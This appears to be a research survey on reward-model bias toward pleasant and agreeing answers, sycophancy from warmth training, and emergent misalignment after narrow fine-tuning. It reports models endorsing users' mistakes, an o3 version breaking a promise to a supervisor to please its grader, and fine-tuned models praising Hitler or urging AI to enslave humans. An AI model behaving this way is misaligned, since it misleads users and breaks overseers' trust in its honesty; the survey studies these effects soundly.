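Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since an assistant should agree with true claims. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Even agreement with valid claims could mislead a reward model, because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a dataset full of such claims can teach it to associate agreement in general with reward. These figures concern approval rather than pleasantness, since an answer can endorse a gloomy claim as easily as a cheerful one.

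### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on sentiment. The study gave ten leading open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. That was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

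One small Gemma reward model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words about violence. A Llama reward model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, which are useless as answers to the question but not unpleasant.

The researchers compared the scores with two word lists that psychologists use to measure sentiment. The more positive a word was, the higher it scored, as it should when the question asks for the greatest thing. Scores also rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05), and eight of the ten models showed this pattern. A reward model with this pattern separates "nice" from "wonderful" more sharply than "bad" from "terrible". The test treats the models as independent, but three developers made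 eight of them and all ten started from Llama or Gemma, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be from ten independent models.

When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. The slope was now steeper on average among negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this. A fixed preference for positive words can't explain why negative words scored higher, so the models must combine a word's valence with what the question asks for.

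The models also don't score answers to the "best" and "worst" questions in opposite ways. Many tokens scored low on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both. Christian and colleagues conclude that the models may score answers along several dimensions. One of these is probably whether a token is a sensible answer at all.

Common words also tended to score higher. For "the best thing ever", all ten models showed this effect, but only two still did once the researchers held sentiment constant. Positive words are more common in English, so higher scores for common words can partly reflect higher scores for positive ones. For "the worst thing ever", holding sentiment constant raised the number of models showing the effect from seven to eight, so sentiment doesn't account for the whole effect.

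A comparison with human rankings suggests that the reward models rank emotional goods higher than people do. On the website EloEverything, 12,515 volunteers chose between pairs of Wikipedia topics, and their choices put "Universe" first. The reward models ranked it 320th on average, and five of the ten ranked "Unconditional love" first. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the volunteers are not a representative sample and they saw pictures that the models were not given.

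Researchers can test every possible one-token answer, so they won't miss an extreme case. But asking for the greatest thing ever has no correct answer, so these questions can't show whether a reward model would score a pleasant answer above a correct one. Factual questions with grim answers would be a better test. For example, a reward model should score "plague" above "love" when the question is which disease killed millions of Europeans in the 1340s. Longer answers, unlike single words, can also report something terrible in a pleasant tone.

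Training a reward model fixes only the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable. When the researchers searched for longer answers, the best three-token answer they found for "the greatest thing" scored 9.4 in the small Gemma model, and the best for "the worst thing" scored 4.6. This gap may mean nothing, although it looks like a bias against negative answers.

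### Values that come from the pretrained model

If reward models reuse directions learned in pretraining, those built on different pretrained models should disagree even after identical reward training. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) by comparing how reward models ranked words for agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with how they ranked words for communion, such as "love" and "friendship".

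Across 27 positively worded questions, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words before preference training.

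The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with the same data and settings. The gap narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training on 77,000 pairs. Overcoming most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, which still didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen.

This supports the idea that a reward model builds on what is already in the hidden state. It doesn't show that the model builds on valence, since love and freedom are both pleasant and the two families differ over which kind of good they rank higher. These studies also don't measure how much the reward depends on a general good–bad direction. Researchers could measure this by removing that direction just before the reward layer and checking which rankings change. If the model still gave higher scores to correct answers but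 no longer to cheerful ones, the direction would mainly represent tone.

### Correct answers that users don't want

When a user is mistaken, an answer can't both agree with the user and be correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score.

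Training can turn a modest difference in reward into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, β is 1, and agreeing answers score 1 point more than corrections. Agreement then has a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, and correction has a weight of 0.8. After rescaling, the model agrees 0.54/1.34, or 40%, of the time. If corrections scored 1 point more instead, agreement would fall to 8%.

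Shapira and colleagues checked this prediction by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the kept answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

The experiment shows that reward models sometimes score approving answers above correct ones. Valence could still be part of the cause, because answers that agree with users are usually also more pleasant than answers that correct them. Testing warmly worded corrections and flatly worded endorsements would help separate the effect of approval from that of valence.

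But most sycophancy may begin before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families at each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

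The two results are compatible. If agreement earns the higher reward on a third of questions and correction does on the rest, preference training will encourage both, and the average could rise or fall. All three families were also trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the study is a better test of the preference data than of reward models.

### Training a model to be warm

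*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested the effect of training on answers meant to differ from the originals only in tone. GPT-4o rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. Five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, then learned to imitate the rewritten replies. The training used no reward model, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the examples and from what the models already associated with warmth.

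The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. What else the user wrote also mattered:

| User's message | Increase in errors after warmth training |
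|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates.

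This study bears most on valence, since warmth makes the tone of an answer more positive. It fits the steering experiments in which a "loving" direction made Claude less truthful. But the rewriting also added validating language, which is a form of approval, and the cold replies had neither the positive tone nor the validation. The effect of the user's mood suggests that approval or comfort is the cause, because sadness made the errors more common, whereas anger, which is also negative, had no significant additional effect. Training a model on replies that are cheerful about the subject but don't support the user would show whether positive tone is enough.

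The rewriting may also have softened some corrections despite the instructions. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewritten messages with the originals, which is too few to rule out changed facts in a small proportion of the messages.

### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to seek a grader's approval in particular. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders and watched whether their behaviour followed. The method has three steps:

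1. Write thousands of fictional articles and memos in which the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in Python and users prefer another. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks. If the model sides with the grader, the two copies will write their loops differently, each in the style it thinks the grader rewards.

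They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leadership, the preference for either side changed much less across versions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap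 grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

These results are about approval and provide almost no evidence about valence. Neither way of writing a loop is more pleasant, and the researchers described the competing authorities in similarly neutral or positive terms, so a general attraction to good things wouldn't explain whose preference the model follows. The o3 results involve an automated grader for code, so they show that a model can learn to seek approval without a reward model trained on human preferences.

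### Giving each quality its own score

One remedy is to stop asking for a single judgment. A multi-attribute reward model scores several qualities separately and then adds them up:

r = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₖsₖ,

where each s is a score for one quality, such as accuracy or warmth, and each β is its weight. Developers can read the weights, which they can't do with a direction in a hidden state.

In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had a Gemma model choose between answers according to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, then used its choices to fit weights for qualities such as sycophancy. The weight for sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages it. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same bias without anyone noticing. The researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable qualities could not have positive weights.

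Such a constraint can hide a bias as well as remove it. Suppose warmth and sycophancy scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6, and an unconstrained linear fit gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Forcing the sycophancy weight to zero raises the warmth weight to 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68. The extra 0.18 comes from the reward for sycophancy, but it now looks like an acceptable reward for warmth.

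Scores can also mix qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. They trained one small Llama model with rules that emphasised these values and another with rules that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the second. With randomly chosen values, the same comparison sometimes showed an increase and sometimes a decrease. A score labelled "empathy" can therefore reward agreement unless its rules explicitly allow an empathetic answer to disagree.

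### Matched pairs and agreement penalties

Another approach changes the pairs of answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolates one surface feature at a time and compares how much it affects the preferences of models and people. Researchers could match answers for tone in a similar way. In the earlier example with correctness and pleasantness, equally pleasant answers would not differ along the pleasantness direction, so training would never add weight to it.

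Matching would not remove any weight already there. Removing it requires pairs in which a correct but unpleasant answer is preferred to a pleasant but incorrect one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend rebalancing preference data so that agreement isn't rewarded most where users need correcting, though they don't test this.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead:

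corrected reward = r − λA,

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise. They prove that the right choice of λ stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the trained model's behaviour as little as possible. In the example where agreeing answers scored 1 point more, λ would be 1 and agreement would stay at 20%. They haven't trained a model with this correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal made the highest-scoring answers less sycophantic. The penalty depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

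The same reward model can look useless or fairly good at moral judgment depending on how researchers word the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on items from the ETHICS benchmark. On one set of items, the models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 with one prompt template and between 0.693 and 0.787 with another.

A better test would use several templates and vary correctness, pleasantness and agreement independently. For example, a user who thinks antibiotics cure flu asks whether that is true:

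| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No, but most people recover without them. | No, and flu kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. |
| Wrong | Yes, you'll feel better tomorrow. | Yes, and without them you'll probably die. |

The difference between the rows shows how much the reward model rewards correctness, and the difference between the columns shows how much it rewards pleasantness. In this version, the wrong answers also agree with the user. If the test is repeated with a user who doubts that antibiotics work on flu, the correct answers agree with the user instead, so any change in the gap between the rows measures the reward for agreement.

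## Why training on one kind of bad behaviour can spread to others

Training can change a model's answers on subjects the training examples never covered. For example, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can spread to others, and published the finding in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. According to Zvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, they originally wanted to find out whether models can describe their own habits. The models gave themselves low scores for alignment with human values, so the researchers tried other questions. Some answers praised Hitler, called for AI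 to enslave humans or gave malicious advice.

Several variations narrowed down the cause:

- Training on secure code produced no misalignment.
- When users asked for the insecure code for a computer security class, most of the misalignment disappeared.
- When the training answers were insecure only after a trigger phrase, the model was misaligned only after that phrase.
- Training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, produced some misalignment.

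The code for the security class was just as flawed, but it deceived no one. Incorrectness alone therefore doesn't seem to spread. The trait that spreads is closer to moral wrongness, or to acting against what the user wants.

### How often it happens

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore reports each rate with the questions used to measure it. The table adds results for open models from that paper, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

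| Model | Training data | Questions | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | insecure code | 8 selected | 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | insecure code | 48 fixed in advance | 6% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 14B | insecure code | the same 8 | 1.8–5.2% | Nadaf |
| Qwen2.5 14B | insecure code for teaching | the same 8 | 4.5–8.0% | Nadaf |
| Qwen2.5 14B | bad advice | 83 | 27.7% | Nadaf |
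| Qwen2.5 3B | bad medical advice | 168 | 26.8% | Haseeb and Tahir |
| Qwen2.5 3B | risky financial advice | 168 | 34.5% | Haseeb and Tahir |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | bad medical advice | the same 8 | 4.5% | Li and colleagues |

The studies used different judges and thresholds, so the table can't be used to rank the models. When *Position* scored the same answers in several ways, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

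In GPT-4o, training on insecure code written for teaching produced less misalignment than training on the ordinary insecure code, but in Qwen2.5 14B it produced at least as much. Evans told 80,000 Hours that weaker models may not understand what makes the ordinary code harmful, since they would have to notice both the flaw and that the user doesn't know about it.

The effects of training on bad advice spread more readily than those of training on bad code, but bad advice is also more similar to the test questions, most of which ask for advice or opinions. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. The evidence that training on bad medical advice leads to bad advice on other subjects is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on bad code does.

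### The shared misalignment direction

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) looked for a common cause inside the models. They calculated a difference-in-means direction for each model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. The directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Adding the direction to an ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing one model's direction from other misaligned models made them more aligned.

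Haseeb and Tahir found overlap in the attention heads too. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied heads one at a time from each misaligned model into the original, and ranked the heads by how far each one moved the original's hidden states towards the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the top five heads with their original versions cut misalignment from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 39% to 23% in the medical one. Replacing random heads had little effect.

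Some of this overlap may be due to the method, because all three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers written by the medical model. Still, Liga and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5 3B, so researchers could check whether the shared heads that spread misalignment are the same ones involved in judgements of both morals and manners.

Li and colleagues tested whether the shared direction extends beyond advice. The table gives the average cosine similarity between misalignment directions from models trained on different data.

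| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

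If all emergent misalignment came from a shift along one good–bad axis, training on insecure code and training on medical advice should produce similar directions. Noise could explain some of the low cosine similarities between these directions, because a model that is rarely misaligned gives fewer clear examples to average. But noise doesn't easily explain Li and colleagues' results from removing directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. That model was misaligned 4.5% of the time, which fell to 1.3% when they removed the medical-advice direction and rose to 15.3% when they removed the insecure-code direction instead.

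### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice while staying helpful about everything else, or it could learn to behave badly in general. In a later paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo and colleagues argue that training produces the general change more easily.

A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give a bad answer is 3g + n on medical questions and 3g on all other questions, where g is the weight on a general good–bad feature and n is the weight on a feature specific to medicine. Both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so g grows three times as fast as n. When the tendency on medical questions reaches 1, g is 0.3 and n is 0.1. The tendency on all other questions is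 then 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, even though the training data contained no such questions.

The narrow solution (g = 0, n = 1) fits the medical data equally well, but it requires a total weight change of 1, compared with √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32 for the broad solution. Training reaches the broad solution first for the same reason that networks learn strong patterns before weak ones. If the data also included good answers to other questions, g would have to return to zero and the model would learn the narrow behaviour.

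Evans offers a different explanation, based on what kind of assistant would write such answers. Fine-tuning has to produce a personality that fits the examples. An assistant that is malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would be very odd, and ordinary text contains few characters like that. If generally malicious writers are 20 times as common in the training text as writers who are malicious only about code, and both are equally likely to write the insecure code, then the odds after seeing the examples are still 20 to 1 in favour of general malice. Evans adds that no one has a full explanation yet.

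### The case for a single good–bad axis

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson favoured the first kind of explanation, writing in *The Evil Vector* that it was as though the fine-tuning had taken hold of "a single 'good versus evil' vector in concept space". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies' safety plans, similarly suggested that "a central good-evil discriminator" links good conduct to skills such as writing secure code.

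Cho and colleagues propose that the kinds of good were already close together in the model before fine-tuning, so a change to one carries over to the others. This has not been tested. If so, models with more value entanglement should show more emergent misalignment. The existing results don't obviously fit this prediction. Large closed models keep their ratings of morality, grammar and price mostly separate, yet training on insecure code had some of its strongest effects in GPT-4o. A fair comparison would use bad advice instead of insecure code, because even small models can recognise bad advice as bad.

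The aesthetic data provides some of the best evidence for a general axis. Its answers express unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Position* reports that after Llama 3.1 8B was trained on these answers, 5.9% of its coherent replies were misaligned. In Qwen2.5 32B, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from training on bad medical advice. A shared good–bad axis would explain why bad taste and bad advice have such similar effects. But *Position* also reports a misalignment rate of 4.5% after training on harmless toilet humour, so any unusual training data might weaken a model's good behaviour a little.

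*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a similar grouping among the directions for seven traits. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and willingness to accept correction tend to align with one another and oppose those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. Sycophancy is pleasant for the user, so the grouping matches what developers approve of more closely than what users find pleasant.

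Other results are hard to explain with a single axis. In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, training a model to be warm made it less accurate, when it should have become more accurate if all kinds of good moved together. Nadaf measured how the first training step changed the probability of misaligned answers. A step on ordinary, harmless chat raised it slightly more than a step on insecure code did, so the badness of the examples can't be the only thing that matters.

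### The case for a bad character

The main rival account is that fine-tuning selects a persona that the model learned from ordinary text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such personas in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after training on bad advice, then steered with each feature to see whether it caused misalignment. The most effective feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Before answering, reasoning models trained in a similar way sometimes produced text about adopting a "bad boy persona".

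Different features caused different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while a sarcasm feature did reduce accuracy. This fits a collection of characters better than a single axis that lowers morality and correctness together. However, another of the ten most effective features responds to scathing reviews and is associated with words such as "dreadful" and "terrible", so it looks much more like negative sentiment than like a villain.

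The OpenAI results also make a third explanation less likely, that fine-tuning simply reverses earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of similar features in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Both accounts predict this, because stories about villains are full of bad things.

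Nadaf has the most direct evidence that a character is involved in this spread. He had Qwen2.5 14B process the same answers after descriptions of the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. He derived a small set of persona directions from the differences between the hidden states, before any harmful training. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. When he added the persona directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

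Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the spread can be blocked separately. The persona directions could also include the general evaluative direction, because "dangerously reckless" is a much more negative description than "carefully cautious", even though the answers were identical. Nadaf's comparison directions, for style and topic, don't rule this out. A contrast between two equally harmless speakers, one miserable and one happy, would be a better control.

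Li and colleagues think the persona account is wrong. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the model's hidden states. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such pattern on average.

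The correlations under the evil instruction varied widely around that average, from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. In Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same pattern as fine-tuning. A learned character also doesn't have to appear in every answer. Evans describes the fine-tuned model as a mixture that sometimes gives the old helpful answer and sometimes a malicious one, even to the same question. Questions that resemble the training data might bring out the bad character more often.

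### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The simplest missing measurement is the cosine between a misalignment direction and a valence direction. No one seems to have published it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) provides a method that researchers could adapt. It subtracts the average of four negative emotion directions from the average of four positive ones, then compares the result with a separate sentiment direction. It also calculates coverage, the share of a direction's squared length that lies within the space of the emotion directions:

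coverage = ‖Ps‖² / ‖s‖²,

where s is the sentiment direction and P projects it onto that space. Replacing s with a misalignment direction would show how much of it the emotion directions account for. If the misalignment direction had a cosine of −0.5 with valence, for example, the valence line alone would account for 25% of its squared length.

A large negative cosine wouldn't settle the question, because misaligned answers often describe unpleasant things, such as murder or self-harm. Researchers could test this more clearly by removing only the valence direction during fine-tuning. If misalignment still spread, valence would not be how it spreads. They could also remove valence from Nadaf's persona directions and repeat his experiment. Nadaf ran a similar check with the default assistant persona's direction, which overlapped with the persona directions, and misalignment still fell to zero.

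The training data could also separate the kinds of good, as a crossed design does for test sentences. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Training answers | If one good–bad axis moves | If training selects a character |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice in a bleak tone | some harmful answers on other subjects | gloomy but honest answers |
| Harmful advice in a cheerful tone | less spread, because the tone pulls the other way | a friendly swindler who is harmful on many subjects |
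| Kind, accurate advice full of grammatical errors | some harmful answers | careless writing with good intentions |

The cold replies that Ibrahim and colleagues used come close to the first row. Training on them didn't make models much less accurate, which is mild evidence against a single axis. However, an accuracy test could miss malicious answers.

Both accounts may be partly right. A villain is a bad character, so a model could represent villains partly through the evaluative direction. Removing that direction would then reduce the spread without stopping it, and the size of the reduction would show how much each account explains.

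### Whether tangled goods help alignment

Yudkowsky called the insecure-code result "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". If good conduct in one area is tied to good conduct in others, developers may be able to train it in a few areas and get it in many. Aaronson compared this to a slider that developers can drag towards good or evil. But he noted that the models have learned the difference between playing good and evil characters, which is not the same as being good or evil. Yudkowsky expected the link to make weaker AI systems useful for longer, but not to hold in a superintelligence.

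The same link can do harm. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI trained not to improve itself, which might turn bad in general if other pressures pushed it to improve itself anyway. Alex Turner of DeepMind thought the result was bad news overall because it showed that training can change a model's values in ways developers weren't looking for.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote a book on the dangers of superintelligence. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, responds to the hopeful reading. It treats the correlation as a small reason for optimism and gives two reasons why it matters little for superintelligence. The first is that the direction inside the model probably isn't real goodness. For example, it might give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. The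 second is that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept controlling what it does.

In steering experiments, adding a "loving" direction made Claude less truthful, which supports the first reason. A more powerful system that pursued such a direction would have more ways to please people without helping them.

The second reason fits how easily fine-tuning changes these models. After GPT-4o became misaligned, Wang and colleagues brought its misalignment close to zero with fewer than 200 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, which shows that good behaviour can spread between subjects too. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that such recoveries can be misleading. Its models also seemed to recover almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the researchers could repeatedly make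 the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Good training also doesn't seem to protect a model from later bad training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining a model on extra text about well-behaved AI made it less misaligned at first. But it still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, as did the models pretrained without the extra text.
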